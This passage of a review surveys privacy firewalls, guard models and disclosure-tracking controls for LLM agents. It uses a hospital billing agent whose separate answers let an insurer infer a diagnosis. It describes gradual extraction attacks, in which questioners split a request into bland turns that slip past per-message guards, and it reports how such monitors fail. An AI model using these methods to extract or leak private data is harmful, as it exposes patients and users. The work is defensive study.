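The filter that removed every named entity was stateless, yet it prevented most of the leaks. The more selective filter kept a list of what the agent had read, but not of what it had already sent. These figures are good evidence that a filter can reduce what an observer learns from a series of queries. They do not show how many of the prevented leaks were composite, because the leakage rate also includes facts that a single query gave away.

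The filters probably worked because the searches often contained revealing words they did not need. An agent can look up a public fact without naming its employer, which makes it hard for an observer to connect the queries to the company. The billing agent can remove much less, because the checker already knows whose bill it is and needs the name of the drug to settle the claim.

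## Turn-by-turn firewalls: each message judged alone

A keyword filter misses paraphrases because it compares strings of text. Many turn-by-turn firewalls instead use a guard model, a language model that checks whether a message breaks a written policy. A guard model can detect a diagnosis even when its wording isn't on a keyword list. But no message in the billing conversation contains the diagnosis in any wording, so checking each message more accurately helps the hospital very little.

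### How a guard model scores a message

Meta's Llama Guard models are a well-documented example. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the input to the first version. The input contains a policy, written as numbered categories with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe in each, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's, followed by the conversation and the answer format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the message violates.

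Behind this verdict is a number. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each word it could write next, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as the message's score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version, explains that a threshold then turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. The firewall blocks a message m under a policy π if

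P("unsafe" | π, m) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. A lower threshold blocks more leaks and also more harmless messages.

The score measures the guard's confidence in its own verdict, not the recipient's confidence about the secret. The earlier calculation assumed an idealised firewall that had data on how common each treatment was among patients, so it could block any answer that would raise the probability of depression above 60%. A real guard model has only the policy and whatever it learned in training.

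Because the policy is part of the input, a hospital can change it without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues report success with new policies supplied this way. For example, the hospital could write that the agent must not state or paraphrase a mental health diagnosis to an insurer. The guard could then block a reply that the patient "has felt very low since spring and is getting help for it", which no word list would catch. A guard that receives the question along with the reply can also catch a confirmation. If the checker asks whether the patient has depression and the agent answers "yes", the guard can detect the disclosure, while a keyword filter on the reply finds nothing.

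The default policy would work badly for the hospital. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the privacy category for Llama Guard 4 forbids content with "sensitive, personal information about private individuals". It doesn't distinguish between recipients. Telling a family doctor about a patient's depression therefore violates the policy as much as telling an insurer, and a billing agent could hardly answer a question about a claim without breaking it.

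Llama Guard's standard input can include earlier messages, but it instructs the model to judge "ONLY THE LAST" one. Some software sends even less. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that sends one user prompt and, optionally, one response per call. The first version of Llama Guard was also trained on single exchanges. Inan and colleagues took only the opening message from each of a set of existing conversations, generated a new reply, and had experts label both. Such pairs contain no examples of what several replies reveal in combination.

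### The billing conversation through a guard model

Suppose the hospital uses the policy about mental health diagnoses and sets the threshold at 0.5. The guard might give the sertraline reply a score of 0.4, because the drug is an antidepressant but the reply doesn't include the reason for prescribing it. It might give weekly psychotherapy 0.3 and the dates of absence 0.1. (These scores are invented.) All three replies pass because each score is below the threshold.

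The guard interprets each reply correctly, but it lacks the information that this checker already knows about the sertraline when the question about appointments arrives.

If the hospital tightened the policy to forbid anything that hints at mental illness, the guard would also block answers needed for other claims. A more capable guard would spot more hints and so block even more of these answers.

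### A firewall that rewrites messages

A firewall can change a message as well as allow or block it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built one for an assistant that plans a trip by negotiating with a travel company's agent. The assistant can read its user's calendar, emails, medical data and purchase history. The company's agent may try to extract private data or sell the user unwanted extras.

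The original design has three parts. An input firewall rewrites the company's messages as plain fields, such as items, prices and dates, and removes persuasive language. A data firewall passes the assistant only what the trip requires from the user's records, in less detail. A trajectory firewall checks the assistant's answers before they go out, and has the assistant try again if an answer breaks a rule, for instance by accepting an unnecessary add-on.

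The researchers simulated conversations with honest and malicious travel agents, then gave GPT-4 pairs of transcripts and the user's goal and had it write the rules. Further pairs could refine the rules. A typical rule might replace exact ages with age groups or block passport details.

A firewall that learns from past conversations in this way is still stateless. Its rules come from simulations that ended before the current conversation began, and they don't change as the assistant discloses more.

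The trajectory firewall was stateful, although the product as a whole is called a firewall just as a turn-by-turn firewall is. It received the record of the current conversation because it had to compare the assistant's choices with the alternatives. But the trajectory firewall's rules came from attacks on the user's budget and calendar, so it checked for bad purchases and unwanted changes, not for facts that together revealed a secret.

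A later revision of the paper drops the trajectory firewall. It keeps the data firewall and turns the input firewall into a converter, and a conventional program checks the converter's output against a fixed format. Each firewall works from the current message or the latest retrieved data, plus the fixed rules, without the conversation history, so a check doesn't need more computation as the conversation gets longer.

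### What the rewriting firewall prevented

In tests of the original design, a GPT-4o assistant revealed private medical data in 70% of conversations with a malicious travel agent. Instructions to stay within the task reduced this to 35%, and adding the data and trajectory firewalls reduced it to zero. With the firewalls, each of the five kinds of privacy attack succeeded at most 2% of the time. The data firewall's rules came from one kind of attack on one of four invented users, but they also worked for the other users and attacks.

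Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the revised design against 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. Without firewalls, 88.5% of the privacy attacks on a GPT-5 travel assistant succeeded. With them, 6.4% succeeded against the users whose conversations had supplied the rules and 9.1% against other users. They report that the assistants did their tasks as well as before or better.

They also compared the revised design with their adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier system that decides whether each piece of data is relevant and passes it on in full or withholds it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for each kind of data.

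| Data the attacker wanted | Pass in full or withhold | Rewriting firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the task and useful for it | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related to the task but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated to the task | 64.6% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that a firewall without memory can stop an agent from volunteering data the task does not need. It remains weak on data the task does need, which includes every fragment in the billing conversation.

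Most of the remaining privacy failures were of two types. Often the assistant gave the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact amount where the benchmark expected a range. In other cases, a permitted field contained more than its name suggested. For example, a field for recent insurance claims held free text that listed specific equipment and sums. A hospital's "appointment type" field could cause the same problem if staff type notes into it.

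Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall makes each field vaguer separately and does not formally account for what the fields reveal together. A region, a family structure and an allergy could still identify someone when combined. They argue that any combination of the vaguer fields reveals less than the same combination of the original values.

In the billing conversation, suppose the firewall describes the psychotherapy as "regular outpatient visits" and the sick leave as "over a month", and these vaguer answers have likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 2 instead of 4 and 3. If the agent still names the drug, the probability of depression after all three answers is 75% instead of 92%. If the firewall also replaces "sertraline" with "a regular prescription", which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability falls to 33%.

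So rewriting can prevent this leak without any record of the conversation, but not when the claim requires the name of the drug.

### Two guards against a patient questioner

In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and the firewall by Abdelnabi and colleagues on conversations from the insurance scenario in CMPL, the benchmark that includes the hospital agent and its adaptive questioner. They gave both controls the disclosure rules and had the firewall learn more rules from earlier conversations in the same scenario.

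| Control | Attacking conversations missed | Effect on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | Flagged 100% of them |
| Firewall by Abdelnabi and colleagues | 2.5% | Share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 0% |

The first column is the evasion rate, the share of attacking conversations that a control never flags. Llama Guard was checking the questioner's messages, so its 65% may include attacks that failed to get a secret from the agent.

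Llama Guard missed most of the attacks and stopped every legitimate conversation. An insurer's question about the patient's current condition can look sensitive because it concerns a named person's health, even though the rules allow it. An adaptive questioner can seek improper information while keeping each message bland. Das and Fioretto conclude that the guard did not account for whether the requested information was appropriate for the recipient, although its instructions contained the rules.

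A mismatch between general safety training and privacy rules may be part of the cause. Das and Fioretto trained a simple detector on general attempts to make models misbehave. In the insurance scenario, it identified improper questions with at most 65% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The firewall let almost no attacks through, but its data firewall also removed facts that the insurer was entitled to have. As a result, the agent could not complete a single claim in the harmless conversations, though it leaked nothing in them. Switching the agent off would protect the patient equally well, so the 2.5% is not evidence that the firewall could tell a proper disclosure from an improper one.

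If the firewall's rules stopped a hospital's billing agent from settling claims, the hospital would discover the problem within hours and could correct the rules, but it might never discover a missed leak.

Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the firewall stayed far more useful in their own tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Das and Fioretto ran it on Qwen 2.5 32B, which is much weaker than GPT-5. Another is the task, since someone can book a trip without revealing much about their health, but a medical insurance claim consists largely of health information. The firewall's rules were also the unedited output of a language model, and Abdelnabi and colleagues advise people to review such rules and test them on new conversations before using them. The 0% is therefore better read as a warning about rules learned badly in one setting than as a fixed property of the design.

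The experiment used only 80 conversations of 20 turns each, including both attacks and harmless conversations, with half set aside for training. A rate of 2.5% is one conversation in 40, so the firewall probably missed a single attack. If there were 40 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, and Llama Guard's could be anywhere from about 48% to 79%. The gap between the two controls is much too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

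Das and Fioretto also had an interest in the outcome. They helped create the benchmark, adapted both controls to it themselves, and were proposing a rival filter that reads the agent's internal activity. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a test by someone without a competing filter would carry more weight.

### Why a different threshold would not help

A hospital whose guard misses too many leaks might lower the threshold. This works if leaking messages tend to score higher than ordinary ones. For example, if a reply that states the diagnosis scores 0.95 and a reply about a bill scores 0.05, any threshold between them separates the two.

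Fragments don't score higher, because the same messages also occur in legitimate claims.

Suppose the same fraction f of messages scores above the threshold in attacking and harmless conversations. If the scores are independent, either kind of conversation has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of getting through n messages without a flag. The table gives the results for 20 messages.

| Messages flagged | Attacking conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
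|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 36% | 64% |
| 10% | 12% | 88% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The two error rates in the last two columns always add up to 100%, as they would if the hospital stopped conversations at random. A guard does better than chance only if its error rates add up to less than 100%.

In the insurance test, Llama Guard missed 65% of the attacking conversations and flagged all of the harmless ones, so its error rates add up to 165%. It was more likely to flag a harmless conversation than an attack. A lower threshold could have caught more attacks, but it would still have flagged every harmless conversation. A higher threshold might have flagged fewer harmless conversations but missed even more attacks.

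The table also shows why a false alarm rate that seems tolerable for single messages can make a guard unusable in conversation. In a separate test on single prompts, Llama Guard caught every attack but flagged 75.7% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a conversation with three harmless messages would have almost a 99% chance of at least one flag. The hospital could act only after several flags, but it would then have to keep a count across messages, which is a record of the conversation.

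The threshold is still useful for explicit leaks. A hospital can set it high enough to allow drug names and appointment types while blocking replies that state or paraphrase a diagnosis.

### Gradual extraction from company assistants

The same weakness matters for office assistants that search a company's documents and emails. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider someone without clearance who tries to learn a confidential fact by asking a series of mild questions. Their mathematical model and their simulations support different conclusions.

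The model treats the secret S as a random variable with entropy H(S). If no answer adds more than ℓ bits to what the earlier answers revealed, the questioner needs at least H(S)/ℓ answers to learn the secret completely. A random nine-digit project code has about 30 bits of entropy, so learning it at one bit per answer would take at least 30 answers.

This is a minimum, and it does not show that any real assistant would give such answers. The paper's graph of leakage rising with the number of questions is also an illustration, not data.

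The measurements are limited. In one simulation, a second model that checked the assistant's output flagged 88% of the unauthorised data but missed some cleverly worded answers. In another small test, 30 of 50 simulated attacks succeeded. After the researchers retrained the assistant on those 30, it resisted 25 of them, but new variants still worked.

Balashov and colleagues also built a detector that follows the sequence of messages and tested it on conversations made in their laboratory. When they set it to flag 10% of harmless conversations, it found 90% of the attacks, compared with 60% for a simple set of rules. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 75% and the rules found 40%.

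These figures need caution because the paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 96% with a 5% false alarm rate, which does not match the 75% in its results. The introduction also mentions a full evaluation section that the paper does not contain. The paper gives little detail to support its most striking claim, that an attacker reconstructed a confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. The study makes gradual extraction from office assistants plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

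### Giving the guard the whole transcript

A defender of guard models could object that a hospital doesn't have to send them one message at a time. It could send the whole transcript and ask whether the latest reply, combined with everything before it, would let the insurer infer a diagnosis.

This addresses the threshold problem well, because the guard can score the same reply differently after different conversations. But it also makes the guard a stateful control. The same model can be stateless in one product and stateful in another, depending on what the developer sends it and what the policy requires.

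A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "firewall" or the model's name which kind of control a product contains. One test is to submit the same reply after two conversations, one in which the recipient has learned nothing about a secret and one in which the reply completes it. If the decision never changes in such tests, the product is in effect judging each message alone, even if it receives the transcript.

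A guard that can see the history may still not use it well. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave guard models the agent's accumulated context and had them approve or block each outgoing message. Averaged over five guard models, the agents protected 47.0% of the items they were supposed to withhold, compared with 35.5% without a guard. Against questioners with optimised strategies, they protected 19.6% with a guard and 8.8% without one.

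Judging by their written reasoning, the guards erred because the private data had reached the agent in an earlier message from its owner. Nothing had blocked that message, so they concluded that passing the data on was acceptable. In contextual integrity terms, they treated a proper disclosure to the agent as permission for a different disclosure to someone else. A billing guard could make the same mistake by reasoning that the patient's treatment is no longer confidential because the agent has already told the checker about the sertraline.

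Wen and colleagues then trained a guard on conversations in which private data had leaked. The agents became much less helpful because the guard blocked more messages and returned only an error, without indicating what the agent could properly say instead.

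## Controls that keep a record of what has been disclosed

Researchers have built several kinds of controls with memory. Some score the risk of the whole conversation, some keep a running total of disclosures, some track where information came from, and some let several agents share their histories. Whether a control would stop the billing conversation depends on what it records.

### Three signals and a combined score

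Mishra and colleagues, whose formal condition for the failure appeared earlier, compute three signals after every turn.

Semantic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose. A small model converts the purpose and a summary of the conversation's current state into lists of numbers, and the drift is one minus their cosine similarity. The accumulation signal measures how much the agent has disclosed about each person or organisation it has mentioned. The compliance signal measures whether the agent is refusing less often, using the slope of a line fitted to the latest turns.

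In the billing conversation, the questions stay on the claim and the agent never refuses anything, so only the accumulation signal can rise. For a single person it is

S₂ = (weight of disclosed attributes ÷ weight of all attributes) × (share of attributes disclosed)²

The suggested weights run from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones, and squaring makes the signal rise faster as a profile fills up. Suppose the hospital tracks four attributes: the drug, the appointment type and the dates of absence, each weighted 0.20, and the diagnosis, weighted 0.35. The three answers then raise S₂ from 0.01 to 0.11 to 0.36. The suggested warning level is 0.20, so the warning comes with the third answer, although the checker's confidence was already 80% after the second.

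If the hospital also tracks four minor attributes at 0.10 each, S₂ reaches only 0.06 after the third answer and there is no warning, even though the checker has learned the same facts as before.

The default combined score is a weighted sum of the drift (0.35), accumulation (0.45) and compliance (0.20) signals. With four attributes and no drift, it ends at about 0.26, well below the suggested warning level of 0.45.

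### Results on human-written conversations

Mishra and colleagues found that a weighted sum also did poorly, so they trained a small neural network to process the signals turn by turn, along with details such as the length of each reply. They trained it only on invented conversations, matching each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on a similar topic. They tested it on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chatbot conversations, all with three user messages.

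They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the whole transcript | 0.695 |
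| Trained network | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard, reading the whole transcript | 0.997 |

The weighted sum ranked the conversations almost backwards. The researchers' explanation, given for a similar comparison, is that ordinary chats wander between topics, which raises the drift signal, while attacks tend to stay on one subject. The trained network did far better, but Qwen3Guard, a small general-purpose guard model, did better still without training on the benchmark. The network's advantages are that it gives a score after every turn and runs in under a millisecond once the signals are available.

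AUROC measures only the ranking, and a hospital also has to choose a threshold. With the threshold carried over from the invented conversations, the network caught 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have to flag about 16% of the harmless ones. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a hospital using that setting would get roughly 180 false alarms for every real attack it caught. (The paper also lists a 100% false-alarm rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% detection, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997.)

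The test also provides little evidence about privacy, because its attacks gradually escalate towards unsafe requests and none involves collecting facts about a patient. The attacks and the harmless conversations come from different collections, so a detector could score well partly by recognising differences in style.

The invented benchmark includes a privacy category, in which a user gathers harmless facts about a person until they become sensitive together. The researchers acknowledge that this category is flawed because its harmless conversations are about famous historical figures such as Marie Curie, while its attacks are about fictional people. The software that looks for names and places finds more of them in the harmless conversations, so the accumulation signal is stronger there than in the attacks. The weighted sum scored 0.159 in this category.

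The trained network scored an AUROC of 1.000 there, but it may have learned only to classify conversations with many recognisable names as harmless. When the researchers left the category out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.000, so it ranked every harmless conversation above every attack. Training on rephrased conversations and four other kinds of attack raised the score to 0.418, which is still worse than guessing. A hospital therefore cannot assume that this detector would recognise an incremental leak.

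### Measuring drift inside the model

NeuroFilter, the filter that Das and Fioretto compared with Llama Guard 4 and the rewriting firewall, reads the agent's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. NeuroFilter saves the activation from one layer after each new message. If aₜ is the activation after message t, the "activation velocity" is the change since the previous one:

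vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the velocities in attacks from those in harmless conversations. The classifier supplies a direction w, and the "cumulative drift" adds up how far each step moved along it:

Cₜ = ⟨v₁, w⟩ + ⟨v₂, w⟩ + … + ⟨vₜ, w⟩

where ⟨v, w⟩ is the dot product. This looks like a record of every step, but the intermediate activations cancel:

(a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) = aₜ − a₀

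so Cₜ = ⟨aₜ − a₀, w⟩. If the position along w goes from 2 to 5 to 4 to 9, the steps are 3, −1 and 5, and their sum of 7 is just 9 minus 2. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the drift equals the displacement between the two endpoints.

The filter's memory therefore comes from the agent's context. The latest activation reflects earlier turns only because the model rereads them each time. If the developer replaces the early turns with a summary that omits the sertraline, the activation no longer reflects it directly. The drift can also fall when the conversation returns to harmless subjects, even though the recipient still has everything the agent disclosed.

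In the insurance test, NeuroFilter caught every attack within three turns. The test was small, however. Catching every attack would be consistent with a true evasion rate of up to about 7% if the test contained 40 attacks, or up to about 14% if it contained 20. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which is impossible with so few conversations. This may be a misprint for 5%, since an appendix reports a single false alarm, which would be 5% if there were 20 harmless conversations.

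A larger test used 450 harmless conversations and 450 attacks that each split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. These attacks are closer to a composite leak, though they were designed to extract things like criminal advice, not private data. Across six models, NeuroFilter classified over 80% of the test conversations correctly after three turns and over 90% at its best.

NeuroFilter adds only about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, but to use it an organisation needs access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models usually do not offer. The filter also has to be trained separately for each setting. The directions for the insurance and job-interview scenarios were almost at right angles, so a filter trained on one would be of little use in the other.

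NeuroFilter's main limitation in the billing conversation is that it tests for improper intent, but a curious checker and a clerk can ask the same three questions. Identical messages in the same context produce identical activations, so the filter must flag both people or neither.

### A budget for each object

Other controls count what the agent has disclosed, regardless of the recipient's intent. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to protect files on a user's computer from a cloud-hosted model that plans the work. Local software describes each file to the model using a few coarse fields, such as its type, its role in the project and its links to other files. A local program called the gatekeeper adds to a running total of disclosures each time it reveals a field.

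The total for an object o is

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δₜ(o)

where Δₜ(o) is the cost of the new fields disclosed in turn t. The gatekeeper refuses any disclosure that would take B(o) above the object's limit. Repeating a field costs nothing, because the planner already has it.

For example, revealing that a file contains code adds 0.5 to the total, and revealing that it handles user logins adds another 2. Revealing a link to the payment software would add 3 more, bringing the total to 5.5. With a limit of 5, the gatekeeper would refuse to reveal the link.

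A hospital could keep a similar budget for what each insurer learns about each patient. How well it works depends on how much each fact counts against the budget. The table compares counting every fact as 1 with counting each fact as the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio from earlier, which gives 3.17 for the drug, 2 for the therapy and 1.58 for the sick leave.

| Facts disclosed | Probability of depression | Total at equal costs | Total at likelihood-based costs |
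|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 50% | 1 | 3.17 |
| Therapy and sick leave | 57% | 2 | 3.58 |
| Drug and sick leave | 75% | 2 | 4.75 |
| Drug and therapy | 80% | 2 | 5.17 |
| All three | 92% | 3 | 6.75 |

If every disclosed fact counts equally, no limit separates the safe combinations from the unsafe ones. A limit of 2 allows the drug with the therapy, which is unsafe, and a limit of 1 forbids the therapy with the sick leave, which is safe under the hospital's 60% rule. If the facts are weighted by likelihood, a limit of 3.75 gives the right decision in every row. This is the base-2 logarithm of 13.5, the factor by which the odds must grow to raise the probability from 10% to 60%. The weighted limit also allows the one safe pair, which Brewer and Nash's conflict classes could not.

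The calculation assumes that the facts are conditionally independent, though. In the example of the two clinics, each fact alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so uses none of the budget, yet together they tell the checker the diagnosis for certain. To catch this, the hospital would have to count the combination against the budget.

The proofs by Yu and colleagues about cumulative disclosure and about linking sessions require each field to count as at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it could still take. A field with six possible values, such as the file type, may therefore have to count as 1.79, but the prototype counts it as 0.5. The researchers describe the default amounts as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

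### What the budget costs and protects

Yu and colleagues tested their system on 60 invented tasks with four cloud models, and none of the passwords, keys or personal details in the files reached the cloud. The coarse fields have no room for such details, so the result was the same when the researchers raised or lowered the limits, and it is not evidence that the budget works.

To test what the fields reveal in combination, a simulated adversary tried to match a description to one of 15 files. Guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file type raised this to 33.5%, knowing the type and role raised it to 78.6%, and knowing all the disclosed fields raised it to 94.1%. The test had no disclosure budget, so it shows why a limit might be necessary but not how well one works. The type and role together use only 2.5 of a budget, so with any limit above that, the adversary could still succeed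 78.6% of the time.

Tight limits made the system less useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, plan quality was 0.80 with limits at the default or three-quarters of the default, 0.64 at half and 0.51 at a quarter.

Budgets also run out. Over 58 tasks run in a row without resetting the totals, average plan quality hardly changed, but on coding tasks it fell from 0.75 to 0.52 because several tasks needed the same files. Similarly, the first few claims for a patient with a long illness would use up the budget, and the hospital would then have to refuse later claims, have a person handle them, or reset the total. A reset makes sense only if the insurer no longer has the earlier answers, which is unlikely because insurers keep files.

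### Masking the earlier turns

*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) deals with a user who gradually reveals personal details to a chatbot that runs on an outside company's model. Local software records each type of detail in the user's messages and updates a score. Once the score reaches a threshold, the software replaces the real details in the conversation history with invented ones before sending the history to the model again. It then restores the real details in the model's reply, so the user sees a normal answer.

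Each type of detail has a weight, which grows by 30% for every other type that has appeared:

score = sum of weight × (1 + 0.3 × number of other types)

A person's name has a weight of 0.60 and a medical condition 0.85, so together they score (0.60 + 0.85) × 1.3 = 1.885. This is below the suggested threshold of 2, so the software would send "Anna Berg has depression" to the outside company unchanged. A name, a city (0.50) and an employer (0.30) score 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24, and the software would mask them. Most people would probably rather share their name, city and employer than their name and diagnosis, but these weights lead to the opposite result.

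Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch the name with the diagnosis. It would also mask a name with an email address, which scores 1.82, but a false alarm does little harm here because the user still gets a normal reply.

Panjwani reports that masking reduced the exposure of real details to zero in four invented conversations of seven to ten turns. But the procedure sends every message unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened at turn 4 in the health-care conversation. By then the company had already received the earlier messages, and rewriting the history cannot remove them from its logs. Masking old turns would help the hospital even less, because the claims checker has already read the agent's replies.

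The software also counts only details it recognises. A user who describes a workplace without naming it adds nothing to the score.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the label, and a program checks that the label allows the recipient before anything leaves the system. If an agent reads an invoice that an insurer may see and a psychiatrist's note that the insurer may not see, a summary based on both gets the stricter label. The program then blocks the agent from sending the summary to the insurer, even if the summary shares no words with the note.

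Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that this check should run outside the agent's model. They examined an earlier defence that instructed the agent to confirm a requester's identity, ask the data's owner for consent and wait for the answer. With these instructions, the agent leaked at most 3% of sensitive items under the attacks the defence was designed for. Under three new attacks it leaked between 44% and 76%, because the model did not recognise the interaction as a request for information and never started the procedure. So a hospital cannot rely on instructions alone to make its agent keep track of disclosures.

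FlowSeal intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Across eight kinds of attack, 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. Agents using it scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The researchers designed both FlowSeal and three of the attacks, so independent testing would be useful. They also assumed that the agent's tools were trustworthy and left out attacks that plant instructions in the agent's input.

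Strict labels alone would block too much. An agent that had read the whole patient file could not tell the insurer the total on a bill, because the reply would inherit the label of the psychiatrist's note. FlowSeal therefore has a language model compare the proposed output with the protected records and decide whether the output reveals any of them. This model can still make mistakes, but it does not see the recipient's messages, so the recipient cannot persuade it to approve a disclosure.

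Labels alone do not solve the billing problem. The labels on the drug, the appointment type and the dates each allow the insurer to receive that item, so they also allow the combination. They record where the information in a reply came from but not what the insurer already has. The hospital would need a rule that gives the combination a stricter label, and would have to check each reply together with the earlier ones.

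### Agents that share what they have been asked

When several agents each hold part of a secret, no agent can tell from its own record how much the questioner has collected. Patil and colleagues tried two defences in the earlier scenarios where a questioner combined facts from several agents.

In the first defence, each agent used its own history to estimate what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. In the second, the agents shared their questions and answers and voted on each new request, and a single vote against a request blocked it. Both defences gave the agents a list of sensitive facts. The table shows the range across three models.

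| Defence | Sensitive conclusions blocked | Harmless conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic condition) | 31–71% | 64–69% |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge and aims | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Voting on a shared history | 86–90% | 66–70% |

When the agents guessed at the questioner's aims, they became suspicious of ordinary requests too. With a shared history, they could see which facts the questioner had actually collected. They blocked nearly as many sensitive conclusions as when they guessed, and the questioner reached slightly more of the harmless ones than with no defence. The questioner still failed to reach about a third of the harmless conclusions, but the share was similar in the basic condition, so the vote was probably not the main cause.

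GPT-5, the strongest model, gained less from sharing. Its agents already protected 92% of secrets with only the list and their own histories, slightly more than any model achieved by voting. With 119 scenarios, though, a difference of a few points could be chance.

A rule that lets any agent block a request would also become stricter as agents are added. If each agent wrongly objected to 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, three agents would block about 14% of them and ten would block about 40%. An organisation with many agents might consult only those whose data is relevant to the request.

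### New conversations and cooperating recipients

A record helps only if it covers everything the recipient has received. The score by Mishra and colleagues and the drift in NeuroFilter both reset with each conversation, and CAMP discards its table of invented details at the end of a session. All three would treat a checker who asked about the drug on Monday and the therapy on Tuesday as a new recipient each time.

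The record can also lose entries within a long conversation. To keep it manageable, Mishra and colleagues suggest retaining only the riskiest entries and letting old ones fade. They acknowledge that a system with a short window could miss that the same person came up at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

The hospital can fix this by keeping a record for each patient and recipient instead of each conversation, much as Brewer and Nash kept one for each analyst. It then has to decide who counts as one recipient. If each record covers an individual checker, two colleagues can ask for one fact each and combine the answers. If it covers the whole insurer, the hospital catches this, but it may also refuse a checker in one department because of an answer that another department never passed on. Since the hospital cannot tell which answers the insurer's staff share with each other, treating the insurer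 as one recipient is safer.

Yu and colleagues assign the budget to the object, so everyone who asks about it would draw on the same total. This would stop any group of recipients, such as an insurer and an employer, from pooling their answers. But the family doctor's questions about the patient's medicines would also use up the budget available to the insurer.

Labels stay with the data in every conversation, so a recipient gains nothing by starting a new one. For the same reason, labels cannot detect when two recipients combine facts that each is allowed to have. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, the shared history covered several agents answering one questioner, so it is unclear how well it would work against several questioners.

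### What the recipient already knew

Every control that counts disclosures is weaker when the recipient has information from elsewhere. Suppose the insurer has learned of the six weeks' sick leave from the patient's employer. It then puts the probability of depression at 25% before it asks the hospital anything, and the drug name raises that to 75%. The gatekeeper would allow the answer because it counts only the drug name, which uses 3.17 of the hospital's budget of 3.75. Adding 1.58 for the sick leave would give the correct total of 4.75, which is over the limit.

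Yu and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how informative outside knowledge can be. If k objects look the same from the disclosed fields, and outside knowledge favours any one of them over another by a factor of at most η, the chance of identifying the right one is at most

η / (η + k − 1)

This also assumes that the objects were equally likely to begin with. With 15 candidates and no outside knowledge (η = 1), the bound is 6.7%. The bound rises to 42% if outside knowledge can make one candidate ten times as likely as another, and to 88% if it can make one a hundred times as likely. Nobody can measure η from the conversation, so an organisation has to guess it.

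Patil and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by asking agents to estimate what the questioner knows. But the agent bases this estimate on its own data, the list of sensitive facts and the earlier questions, none of which would show that a colleague had mentioned the psychotherapy. Dwork and Naor's result means that no useful system can solve the problem completely. A hospital can still allow for facts that an insurer very probably has, such as those on earlier claims.

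### Refusals that give something away

A refusal that depends on the true answer can reveal that answer, so a likelihood-based budget has to deduct the same amount for every drug name, whichever drug the patient takes.

The gatekeeper by Yu and colleagues avoids most of the problem because it scores disclosures by field and estimates the score before it carries out a request. They count a refusal as disclosing nothing, but each link between files scores 3, so a refusal could indicate that a file has many links.

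Shim and colleagues found that an agent's selective refusals can reveal facts it never writes down. When they asked an agent to edit a document that mixed true and false statements about someone, its refusals to change certain statements showed which were true. Agents following the earlier consent instructions leaked information this way because they were trying to protect it. A control therefore has to treat actions and refusals, as well as text, as disclosures.

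Explanations carry the same risk. Mishra and colleagues propose attaching a report to each intervention to explain it to users and auditors. Their sample report names a project and marks it as confidential. Those details would help an auditor, but they would also confirm a questioner's suspicion that the project was worth asking about.

### The record as a new risk

A control can work out what a recipient could infer only by combining facts that the organisation might otherwise have kept apart. The shared history in the voting defence contains the agents' answers as well as the questions, so after a few requests every agent taking part could hold a customer's name, purchases and insurance claims, which the company had deliberately divided among three departments. Someone who got into any one of those agents would find all three together.

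A log of everything a hospital has told insurers about a patient would summarize the most revealing parts of the patient's file, so the hospital would have to protect the log at least as well as the file.

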